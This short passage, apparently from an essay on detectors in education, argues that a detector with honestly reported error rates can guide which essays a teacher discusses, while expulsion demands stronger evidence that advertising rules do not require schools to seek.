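A detector with honestly reported error rates can still help a teacher decide which essays to discuss with students. A false flag then leads to an awkward conversation with an innocent student, and an error rate of 1 in 200 may be acceptable for that purpose. Expulsion requires much stronger evidence, but advertising rules don't require schools to look for it.
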